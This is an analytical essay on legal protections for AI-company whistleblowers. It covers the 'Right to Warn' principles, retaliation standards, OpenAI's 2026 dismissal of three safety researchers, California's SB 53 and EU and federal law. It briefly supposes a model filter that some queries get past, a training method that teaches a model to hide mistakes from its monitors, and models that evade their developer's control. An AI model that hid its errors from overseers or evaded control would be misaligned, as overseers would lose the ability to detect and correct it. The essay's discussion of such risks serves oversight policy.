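| A culture of open criticism | The same, but without trade secrets or other intellectual property | The same people and the public |
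| No retaliation for public disclosure after other processes have failed | All confidential information related to the concern | The public |

The signatories wanted the anonymity to be "verifiable", so that employees need not take the company's word for it. Saunders gives the example of a phone line to one board member, who can recognise the caller and might prefer to avoid embarrassment. He would instead send each report to the whole board and to outsiders at the same time, so that nobody could quietly suppress it.

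OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Its spokesperson mentioned the new Safety and Security Committee and an anonymous "integrity line" for staff, opened that April. Daniel Ziegler, one of the signatories, answered that outsiders would find it hard to tell how seriously the company took its commitments.

### Leaks, mistakes and candour

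LawAI warns that if the law protected everything employees said about frontier models, a company could obtain a competitor's secrets by hiring its staff. Criminals or foreign governments could also use published details to copy dangerous capabilities. For instance, a full account of how OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face could serve as instructions. The principles address much of this by sending sensitive details to regulators and experts, but the principle on public disclosure after other processes have failed lacks the exception for trade secrets.

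Employees can also be wrong, because they rarely see all of a company's safeguards, and a false alarm can make people less willing to believe the next warning. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* questioned why the signatories had offered so few specifics and considered the secrecy agreements as one explanation. That explanation would support the letter's main complaint, but the signatories may also have had no particular incident to report, and outsiders couldn't tell which was true. An employee's mistake does much less harm if a competent person checks the claim in private first, which is a good reason to prefer an expert recipient to the press.

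Outside disclosure could also make colleagues less candid. An engineer who thinks others may publish her doubts might stop putting them in writing, and then her managers and any later investigator would lose the record. Saunders imagines a company whose staff openly tell each other that they don't care whether its AI makes fair decisions, and thinks an employee should be free to report this outside. That seems reasonable, but the staff might respond by watching what they say in meetings without taking any more care over fairness. Saunders replies that it is healthier to discuss small concerns openly than to cover them up and have the cover-up become a bigger story.

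The letter gives no evidence of how large this loss of candour would be. It would probably be smaller for confidential reports to a regulator than for public ones, because colleagues have less to fear if their words aren't published.

### Public disclosure as a last resort

The signatories accepted that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and should begin with an anonymous process once an adequate one exists. Until then, they wrote, employees should remain free to go to the public. The letter therefore limits disclosure, which critics who read it as a demand for unlimited leaking overlook. But the duty to begin with the anonymous process is less strict than it looks, because it applies only after a company has built one that meets the signatories' standard.

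OpenAI's present arrangements show how hard that standard is to meet. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, third parties or society, whether or not anyone has broken a law, which is about as broad as the letter asks for. But AIWI finds it unclear whether the people who handle reports are separate enough from executives and the legal and personnel departments. Sharing information with an independent safety organisation is also risky, because OpenAI dismissed three researchers in autumn 2026 for allegedly doing so, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI wrote on X that he knew of no law protecting it. By the letter's standard, OpenAI's staff could probably still claim the freedom to go public, though the company would presumably disagree.

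The letter also doesn't define when a process has failed. The process clearly fails in Saunders's example, where the company promises an answer within 30 days, none comes, and the employee then goes to a reporter, disclosing as little as she can. But if an independent board member with technical help studies her evidence and rejects it with reasons, she has lost the argument without being ignored. Allowing her to publish anyway would make every other process optional. It would be sensible to reserve public disclosure for rebuffed concerns, meaning those that got no answer, no answer on the merits, or an answer from someone without the power or independence to act.

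### When the proof is a trade secret

Suppose an engineer discovers that a certain kind of question gets past the filter meant to stop her company's model from helping people make weapons. The flaw comes from the filter's design, and she can't prove the flaw exists without explaining that design, which is a trade secret. Her managers think the risk is small and plan to release the model.

She could say publicly that she considers the safeguards weak. A company that had adopted the letter's principles would not punish her for that opinion, but outsiders would have little reason to believe her. She could add that the filter failed in, say, 30 of 100 attempts. That figure is confidential but probably not a trade secret, so the principle on open criticism would cover it. Her claim would be more convincing with the figure, but attackers would also learn that the filter has a weakness.

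Anonymous reporting suits her best because she can give the whole design to people who will keep it secret. The independent organisation could repeat her test and publish only its conclusion. Saunders similarly suggests that a credible organisation could say, without giving details, that it has received worrying reports and thinks the company is behaving irresponsibly.

The law does not fully support this solution. The 2016 act protects her only if she reports a suspected violation of the law to an official or a lawyer, and a weak filter may not be illegal. She could therefore risk a trade-secret claim even for a confidential report to the government, unless another statute protected her. A company that adopted the letter's principles could remove much of this risk by promising in writing not to sue.

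If every confidential route failed, she would have to decide whether to publish the design. A literal reading of the principle on public disclosure would protect her if she did, since the design relates to her concern and she can't prove the concern without it. But publication would give the method to the people the filter is meant to stop. She would do better to publish the failure rate and withhold the design, even if fewer people believed her.

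The answer could be different if the secret were a training method that taught the model to hide its mistakes from the people monitoring it. Publishing that method would cost the company money and help its rivals, but it would be much less useful to an attacker, and other companies could learn to avoid the same mistake. The letter treats both as "trade secrets and other intellectual property interests". An employee deciding what to publish should ask separately whether a detail is valuable to competitors and whether someone could use it to cause harm.

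## Retaliation and ordinary discipline

*Retaliation is* harm that an employer does to an employee because the employee raised a concern. Dismissal is the most obvious form, but a poor review or removal from a project also counts. The employer's reason separates retaliation from ordinary discipline. If a company dismisses an engineer a month after she objected to a release, the reason may be her objection, or it may be misconduct for which the company would have dismissed anyone.

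It is often hard to tell whether a dismissal is retaliation or ordinary discipline, partly because people who speak up may break a rule in doing so. An engineer who wants to show that her company skipped a test might copy files she isn't allowed to copy, or discuss them with an outside expert. Her employer can then cite a genuine violation, whatever its real reason for dismissing her.

The employer also holds most of the evidence, including managers' messages about the employee and the files on other people who broke the same rule. She will usually see these only if she sues and a court orders the company to hand them over. Managers themselves may not know which of their reasons mattered most. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general could not establish whether employees' objections had caused their lower ratings.

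Courts therefore rely heavily on indirect evidence, such as how soon the punishment followed the report, whether colleagues were punished less severely for the same conduct, and whether the employer kept changing its explanation or skipped its usual procedures. Any of these can have an innocent explanation. For instance, a company may skip steps because it fears that the employee will delete something.

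### Two standards of proof

Under the "but for" standard, the employee must show that she would probably have kept her job if she had not made the report. The report needn't be the only reason she lost it. The US Supreme Court adopted this standard in 2013 for retaliation claims under the main federal law against workplace discrimination.

The "contributing factor" standard is easier on employees. The employee has to show only that the report played some part in the decision. The employer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have made the same decision without the report. That requires much stronger proof than "more likely than not", but less than a criminal conviction does. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people who report certain kinds of fraud at public companies, uses the contributing factor standard. So does the general whistleblower law in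 California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

The Supreme Court explained the standard in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024). Trevor Murray wrote research on commercial mortgage bonds for the bank UBS and had to certify that it reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant it, and UBS dismissed him soon afterwards, in early 2012. A jury awarded him about $900,000, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not told the jurors that Murray must prove "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court unanimously ruled that he did not have to. He could win, for example, even if his supervisor had felt no hostility and had honestly thought he would be happier in a job without the certification rule.

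After the ruling, the appeals court overturned the verdict again in February 2025, because the trial judge had let jurors count anything that "tended to affect" the decision, when the report had to have actually contributed to it. Thirteen years after losing his job, Murray still had no final award, which suggests that even a favourable standard may do little for someone who needs a salary now.

To compare the standards, suppose that the evaluator whose test ended after 150 attempts reports this to a state regulator, and that the law protects her report. A routine scan then finds that she emailed the test log to her private account, which company rules forbid. Her manager recommends dismissal and adds in a message that she has "already gone to the state about us". The company dismisses her. It has caught ten other people sending similar files home, and it dismissed six of them and warned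 four.

She probably loses under the "but for" standard, which requires a more than 50% chance that the report made the difference. The company's record suggests a 60% chance that it would have dismissed her anyway, which leaves 40%.

Under the "contributing factor" standard, she probably wins. Her manager's message is good evidence that the report played a part, so the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Courts don't define "clear and convincing" as a percentage, but six dismissals out of ten would hardly be enough. If the company had dismissed all ten, it would probably win under either standard. A real court would also consider how sensitive the log was and how the other cases differed, but the example shows that the result can depend on what each side has to prove.

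The case is harder if the company searched her email only because she had made the report. Without the report, nobody would have found the violation, so in a literal sense the report caused her dismissal. A federal appeals court rejected this reasoning in 2016, in *Koziara v. BNSF Railway*. A track worker's injury report had led the railway to discover that he had taken some of its used ties (the beams under the rails) without permission. The judges held that this did not make the report the railway's reason for dismissing him. An employee who plans to report something should therefore expect her employer to look closely at her conduct and to be able to use what it finds.

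### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI was less specific, saying an investigation had found that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Journal, citing anonymous sources, later identified them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

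All three did work that involved outsiders or oversight. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, one of the outside groups investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni also worked on that investigation and on an effort to get several companies to keep their models *monitorable*, meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to notice bad behaviour. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases.

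On 8 October they published an open letter to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, including the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. In it, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, answered both the reasons they had heard from the company and the rumours among its staff:

| Allegation or rumour | The researchers' reply | Evidence that could settle it |
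|---|---|---|
| They told The Information that newer models might be harder to monitor | None of them was the source, and the article harmed their own work | The findings of any leak investigation |
| Korbak communicated improperly with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they then stood | The policies in force and his messages |
| Balesni shared sensitive material in his work with other companies | He checked with his managers and removed sensitive details first | The material and his managers' replies |
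| Wang read an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, opened the email by accident and told the executive within minutes | Access logs and her requests to IT |
| They were involved in sharing a board-level memo | Nobody raised this with them, and it rests on a mistaken assumption | The memo and a record of who had it |

OpenAI replied on X the next day that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reported that the company called the conduct a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not publish the details.

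Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Wang said OpenAI gave the executive's email as the reason for her dismissal. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. This statement neither confirms nor denies Korbak's account, which therefore rests on his word.

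#### Whether the rules were clear

OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers wrote that "internal policies were being developed in real time" because nobody had run such an investigation before. Both may be partly right, since a general rule on sensitive information can be clear even if nobody has written down how it applies to an outside investigator the company invited in.

The researchers also say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. METR could hardly have investigated the break-in without learning things that weren't public. Korbak was METR's technical contact, so the dispute over him is probably about what he had permission to share and how.

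Constantin (2026) later wrote in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI had reportedly dismissed the three after checking their personal phones. The company found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. OpenAI suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026).

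Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, since many people use them for ordinary privacy. Using them could still break a rule if OpenAI requires staff to keep records of their work with outsiders. Deleted messages also make it harder for the researchers to prove that they shared nothing improper. Public accounts do not establish whether OpenAI had a written rule about Signal, or on what terms the researchers let the company check their phones.

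#### How strong the case for retaliation is

*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that the three say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety. To support that, they would need to identify which concern provoked the company. Although *Pacing the Frontier* credits Wang with coining the term "pacing", her support for the letter is an unlikely candidate because OpenAI also backed it.

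Their campaign inside the company is a more plausible motive for retaliation. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) describes them as fighting to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them. This could have made them unpopular with colleagues who wanted faster progress or fewer leaks. But they wrote that Balesni did his work in discussion with board members and top executives, and understood that senior people supported him. If so, it is unclear why OpenAI would punish him for it. Its leaders may have disagreed with one another or changed their minds, but no public evidence shows either.

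The timing of the dismissals is consistent with both a search for the source of a leak and a desire to get rid of people who worked closely with outsiders. METR published its report in late August, and The Information's article appeared on 1 September. Sam Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access on 12 September, and news of the dismissals came less than three weeks later.

OpenAI's explanation has stayed the same, which counts slightly in its favour, though a vague explanation is easy to keep consistent. Its procedure looks worse, because the researchers say that nobody gave them a chance to answer the suspicion about the board memo and that Korbak got no written reason. However, US employers often dismiss people this way, and a company that fears a leak has a reason to act abruptly. OpenAI has not published the most useful evidence, which would be how it treated other employees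 who used disappearing messages or kept access they no longer needed.

The public evidence isn't enough for anyone outside OpenAI to tell whether this was retaliation, justified discipline or some of both. The answer may also differ for each of the three people.

#### What followed

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the dismissals. According to Constantin, they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked Altman to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information. They gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer. A full reply would fill some of the largest gaps in the story, but a letter from individual members, unlike a subpoena, does not compel a company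 to answer.

The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast to ship the models on time. If any of the three researchers gave that warning, the claim of retaliation would be stronger, because that researcher would have raised a specific concern that proved correct and embarrassed the company.

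In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promises to outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They did not ask for their jobs back. OpenAI's November rule covers proposals that the company disclose an incident, but not what a researcher may say to an evaluator on an ordinary working day.

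### Two earlier cases at OpenAI

In April 2024, news came out that OpenAI had dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks after an internal investigation. Silicon UK noted that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* described him as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman.

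Aschenbrenner gave his version that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. After a security incident, he sent the memo to board members, and human resources formally warned him for doing so. He said the alleged leak was a separate safety planning document that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing anything sensitive. Such sharing, he said, was normal at OpenAI at the time.

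He also said the company told him that the security memo was the reason it was dismissing him instead of giving him another warning. If this is accurate, the memo would meet even the "but for" standard, because without it he would have received only another warning. OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure, and that it disagreed with his description of its security.

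thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, went through Aschenbrenner's account and concluded that, if true, it sounded like an unsuccessful hunt for a reason to dismiss him. He added that it would be even worse if OpenAI really did dismiss people for discussing non-confidential facts about safety with outside colleagues. Aschenbrenner also said he had declined to sign the staff letter supporting Altman in November 2023, despite pressure to do so, which gives another possible motive. All of this depends on the word of one party to the dispute. Still, the resemblance to 2026 is striking, since Balesni too says that he removed sensitive details and followed the company's norms. OpenAI's staff had apparently gone more than two years without a shared understanding of what they could send to outside researchers.

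The third case involves an accusation of sex discrimination rather than one about confidentiality. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president for product policy, who had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that she had doubted whether the company could keep such material away from teenagers or adequately block content involving child exploitation. OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male colleague. She called the accusation "absolutely false", and the company said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

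Here the alleged misconduct and the concern are separate, so a court could examine each without deciding what counts as a secret. It could ask who made the discrimination complaint, whether that person knew or cared about adult mode, and how OpenAI handled similar complaints. OpenAI has good reason not to publish its evidence, because a colleague who complains of discrimination deserves privacy and may also need protection from retaliation. An executive who opposes a product must still follow the rules on how to treat colleagues, but a serious accusation against her doesn't prove that the company would have dismissed a supporter of the launch accused of the same conduct.

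These cases differ too much to prove a pattern, and all come from one company that attracts an unusual amount of press attention. Each time, OpenAI gave a reason unrelated to the employee's concerns, as an employer would whether or not it was retaliating.

### The chilling effect

A *chilling effect* occurs when people avoid things they are allowed to do because they fear punishment and can't tell where the limit is. The dismissals could have this effect even if OpenAI was right about all three researchers, because their colleagues haven't seen the evidence. They know only that three safety researchers, two of whom worked closely with outsiders, suddenly lost their jobs.

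Suppose an engineer wants to ask an outside evaluator about a strange test result. She is almost sure the message is allowed, but she sees a 2% chance that the company will later call it a breach and dismiss her, which would cost her $1 million in unvested equity. Her expected loss from sending it is $20,000, while the benefit goes mostly to other people, so she will probably not send it. If a hundred engineers with similar messages reason the same way, none of the messages will be sent, even though the company would have objected to only about two of them.

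A clear rule reduces the engineer's risk even if the rule is strict. If OpenAI told her to use a company channel, leave out model designs and get approval from a named person, she could follow those steps and send the message without fearing discipline. A vague rule that managers usually enforce leniently may deter her more, because she can't be sure they will be lenient with her. But a clear rule against all contact with outsiders would also silence employees, because it would leave them no permitted way to send such a message.

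Korbak and colleagues said in their letter that former coworkers had become afraid to speak and work as they used to, and that everyone at OpenAI was "left guessing where the line is". They were well placed to hear this, but they were also defending themselves, and they didn't say how many people had told them this. Wang went further on X, warning those still at OpenAI that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next, though even a sincere warning like that may itself frighten people.

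Some of the fear predates October 2026. In an interview with Fortune (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of very advanced AI. Nobody has published measurements of the fear from before and after October 2026, so the size of any new effect is unknown.

Less than two months after the dismissals, insiders at OpenAI and Anthropic spoke anonymously to Mills for the Axios article. The dismissals could still have had a chilling effect, because a frightened employee may speak to a reporter who promises anonymity but avoid a conversation with METR that a manager could trace. If so, OpenAI would have fewer careful, authorised exchanges and more of the leaks it was trying to prevent.

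### Confidentiality rules that staff can follow

OpenAI has strong reasons to enforce confidentiality, and someone did tell The Information about Astra's design. Free Press Journal reports that the dismissals came after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, which would have made any company more suspicious. Outside evaluators also depend on confidentiality rules, because executives are less likely to give evaluators employee-like access if they expect secrets to leak.

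A company must also be able to dismiss people who have raised concerns. Otherwise, an employee who expected to be dismissed for misconduct could protect herself by first sending an email about safety. Under the "contributing factor" standard, an employer can still win by proving that it would have dismissed her anyway. To prove this, it needs written rules, records of how it enforced them, and similar penalties for similar conduct. The same records would help honest staff know what they may do.

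Since 2021, US regulators have fined financial firms more than $2 billion for failing to keep business messages that staff sent on private apps. Regulations had required firms to keep these records long before the fines. An AI company could also reasonably ban disappearing messages for work with outside evaluators, provided it wrote the rule down, gave staff an approved alternative and enforced the rule against everyone, including people who had never criticised a release.

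OpenAI may be unable to explain the October dismissals fully without exposing secrets or private information. But it could let the Safety and Security Committee, or an outside lawyer the committee chooses, examine the file and hear from the three researchers. The reviewer could then publish findings on whether each person broke a written rule that existed at the time, and whether OpenAI had punished others equally for breaking it. OpenAI did something similar when it published the main conclusions of WilmerHale's review of Altman's dismissal without releasing the evidence.

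## Which concerns the law protects

Rules about proof help an employee only if the law covers her report. A *protected disclosure* is a report that the law forbids an employer to punish someone for making. Whether a warning about a model is protected depends mainly on its subject, although the recipient and the employee's job can also matter.

### Three thresholds

A *breach-of-law* threshold protects an employee who reasonably believes that her employer has broken a statute or regulation. Most American whistleblower law uses this threshold. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) explains that 44 states have a "public policy exception" that can protect people who lose their jobs over disclosures in the public interest. But courts have required those people to identify a specific statute that the employer violated.

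Under a *danger* threshold, protection depends on the risk, and the employer need not have broken any law. The usual wording is a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, which comes from the federal law that protects government employees. Judges who apply it consider how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how serious it would be. In 2010 a federal appeals court applied it to Teresa Chambers, who had lost her job as chief of the US Park Police after telling The Washington Post that accidents were rising on a parkway where two officers often patrolled instead of the recommended four. The court held that this was a substantial and specific danger, so the harm can be far smaller than a disaster.

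A law with a *catastrophe* threshold protects only reports about very large harms. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

The choice between these thresholds matters most when a dangerous act is legal. LawAI imagines a company that releases a model even though its tests show that the model, with a little coaxing, gives extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. If no law forbids the release, a breach-of-law threshold does not protect a tester who tells the government, while a danger threshold or SB 53's catastrophe threshold probably would. If the model instead helps people build conventional bombs, a danger threshold still covers the tester, but SB 53's does not, however many people the bombs might kill, because its list of weapons includes only chemical,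 biological, radiological and nuclear ones.

### California's general law

LawAI considers section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code the most important existing protection for staff at frontier AI companies, most of whom work in the state. According to the text in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Labor Code* (2026), the section protects an employee's disclosure only if she has reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation. She may tell a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, whether or not such reporting is part of her job.

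The law bars the employer from retaliating because it believes that she "disclosed or may disclose" the information, in Legalfina's wording. A company therefore can't lawfully dismiss an engineer to stop her from writing to the Attorney General. If it does, she can seek her job back and her lost wages, according to Foothill College's *Whistleblower Posting Notice* for staff.

Section 1102.5 has one partial exception to its requirement that a report concern a breach of law. CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, another notice to staff, lists reports of unsafe working conditions alongside reports of legal violations. Because this exception concerns employees' health and safety, it would cover exposed wiring in a server room but not a model that endangers the public.

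### What SB 53 adds

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and it added a chapter on AI whistleblowers to the Labor Code.

The new chapter protects only a "covered employee", which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A person who tests models for biological risk clearly qualifies and a recruiter clearly doesn't. It is less clear whether an engineer who maintains the computers used for testing qualifies. LawAI had praised an early draft for covering contractors and unpaid advisers, but the enacted definition refers only to employees, which leaves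 out many of the outside testers who work with the companies.

A covered employee can use either of two routes. She may report that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. This combines two thresholds, because the danger must be specific and substantial and must also come from a possible catastrophe. The risk has to be foreseeable and material, and the harm has to involve a model doing one of these things:

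- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information that is already publicly available in much the same form. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count towards the $1 billion.

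Alternatively, the employee may report that the company has violated SB 53's rules for developers, for instance by making a false statement about catastrophic risk. Protection for these reports doesn't depend on a minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues write that the law protects safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold, which leaves out these reports and makes SB 53 look somewhat narrower than it is.

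She may make either kind of report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include the press or outside safety organisations. The company may not use a contract to stop her. The legislature added the word "contract" after LawAI pointed out that the draft banned only a "rule, regulation, or policy" against reporting, which might have left individual non-disclosure agreements in force.

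#### The anonymous internal process

A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also give covered employees a reasonable way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. It must send the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out any officer or director accused in the report.

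The quarterly duty may be the most useful part of the process, because it brings a concern to the board even if every manager below would rather it didn't. But it is slow, and a board that hears in September about a shortened test can do little about a release in July. The statute also requires monthly updates on the investigation but doesn't set a deadline for a decision or require reasons for it. The company can therefore truthfully report only that it is still investigating, and a concern can go through the whole process without an answer on its merits.

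OpenAI expanded its own policy soon after the law took effect. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. The policy doesn't explicitly include the further monthly updates or the quarterly reports to directors. The law requires both, and OpenAI may well provide them, but an employee who reads only the policy won't know to expect them. Unlike the statute, the policy doesn't restrict the anonymous channel to covered employees.

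Companies must also tell covered staff about their rights, with a permanent notice at work or in writing each year. This modest duty meets a need. One AI employee quoted by Wilson and colleagues knew of no government channel for whistleblowers and thought using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement.

#### Remedies, and staff whom SB 53 doesn't cover

A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue under the "contributing factor" standard and recover her legal fees if she wins. She can also ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues. The judge must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues, and the order stays in force during an appeal. For someone like Trevor Murray, who litigated against UBS for 13 years, an early order might have been worth more than the eventual damages.

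SB 53 also helps employees outside its narrow definition of "covered employee." It requires a large developer to comply with its own published framework, so a developer that fails to do so violates a state statute. Any employee in California may report such a violation under section 1102.5, and SB 53 explicitly preserves this right for staff who are not covered employees. A salesperson is therefore protected if she reports to the Attorney General that her company skipped a promised safety test.

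An employee's protection can depend on what the company promised. Before SB 53 passed, Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, warned the state's expert advisers that protecting only reports of violated company policies would give companies a reason to write weaker ones. SB 53 avoids the worst of this problem by separately protecting covered employees who report dangers. But most other staff have few violations to report if the company's framework says that it "may" run a test, or leaves the chief executive to judge the remaining risk.

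### New York, Illinois and Britain

Since January 2022, Section 740 of New York's Labor Law has protected current and former employees, and independent contractors, who reasonably believe that their employer is breaking the law or that its conduct poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". They may tell a supervisor or a public body, which includes legislators, courts, regulators and the police. Before going to a public body, they must make a good-faith effort to alert the employer unless, for example, the danger is imminent and serious or they reasonably expect the employer to destroy evidence. Remedies include reinstatement, back pay and, for deliberate or malicious violations, punitive damages.

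Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among states that mostly protect only reports of legal violations, but LawAI quotes an Illinois statute that also goes further. It protects an employee with a good-faith belief in a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". Neither law is specific to AI, which suggests that ordinary employers can work with a danger threshold. But these laws mainly help people who work in New York or Illinois, and most frontier AI staff work elsewhere.

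Google DeepMind's London staff face an even lower threshold. British law protects a worker who reasonably believes that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show that the health or safety of even one person is likely to be endangered.

### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain areas. From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of that Act. Before then, the directive protected an engineer only if her concern fell within another area it covered, such as product safety or data protection.

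The directive covers only breaches of law, but it defines "breach" fairly broadly, including conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically violating it. An employee may also report a breach that hasn't happened yet but is very likely to. The directive protects contractors, volunteers, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and they may go straight to a public authority without telling the company first. They may go public if the authority takes no appropriate action in time, usually three months, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. The directive comes closer to what the "Right to Warn" letter asked for than any American law discussed here.

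The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including those that arise during development, so staff can report a failure to do so. But the Act also excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model reaches the market, and a company could argue that this exempts an internal test of an unreleased model. Even if the company is right, the employee is still protected if she had reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true and that the directive covered it.

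Member states implement the directive through their own laws, so an engineer in Dublin can rely on it but generally not one in San Francisco. AIWI notes that OpenAI is subject to the directive and that the company's policy has separate provisions for the EU and Ireland.

### When telling only the company is not enough

An employee can report the kind of wrongdoing a law covers and still lose protection because she told the wrong person. Paul Somers, a vice-president at Digital Realty, a company that owns data centres, lost protection this way. He told senior managers, but not the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that he suspected violations of securities law, and the company dismissed him.

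Somers sued under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which offers double back pay and lets employees go directly to court. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him. Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC, and the justices held that this definition also determines who can sue for retaliation. The SEC had interpreted the law more broadly in its rules, but the Court found the wording too clear to allow that. Somers might have had a claim under the older Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects internal reports at public companies, but he had missed its 180-day deadline.

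The ruling penalises people for following the usual advice to raise a problem with their manager first. AIWI cites research by Kohn and others on retaliation cases against companies under federal whistleblower laws, in which more than nine in ten of the whistleblowers had reported internally. This suggests that a law that doesn't cover internal reports will fail to protect most of the people who need it, though it doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier, since most people presumably start there.

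The problem comes from one definition in one statute, and lawmakers can easily avoid it. California's legislature amended section 1102.5 to protect "internal complaints" explicitly, according to a filing in the California Supreme Court (2021). For AI staff, *Digital Realty* therefore matters mainly when they have to present a safety concern as securities fraud, for example by arguing that the company misled investors about its precautions. Wilson and colleagues describe that approach as a sign of how little else federal law offers, and note that it fails if the company never made any safety promises.

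### Proposals in Congress

In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792), the first serious attempt at federal protection specifically for AI staff. Its danger threshold covers national security as well as public health and safety. Sayidali and colleagues consider it the strongest of the proposals. They explain that it would protect internal and external reports, require only a reasonable belief, and stop companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration. Their organisation campaigns for such laws, but their comparison of the bill's threshold with SB 53's is easy to check and largely right.

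In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical wording as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment extends protection to contractors. The House bill with the same name as Grassley's, reproduced on congress.wiki, already covered independent contractors, so the amendment may change less than they imply.

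Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill. A later text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. It was still a bill then, so the amendment could not yet protect anyone.

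#### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a much broader AI law in June 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office says the draft's whistleblower section protects employees and independent contractors who lawfully report "a violation of federal AI law". That wording seems to make a breach of law the threshold for protection.

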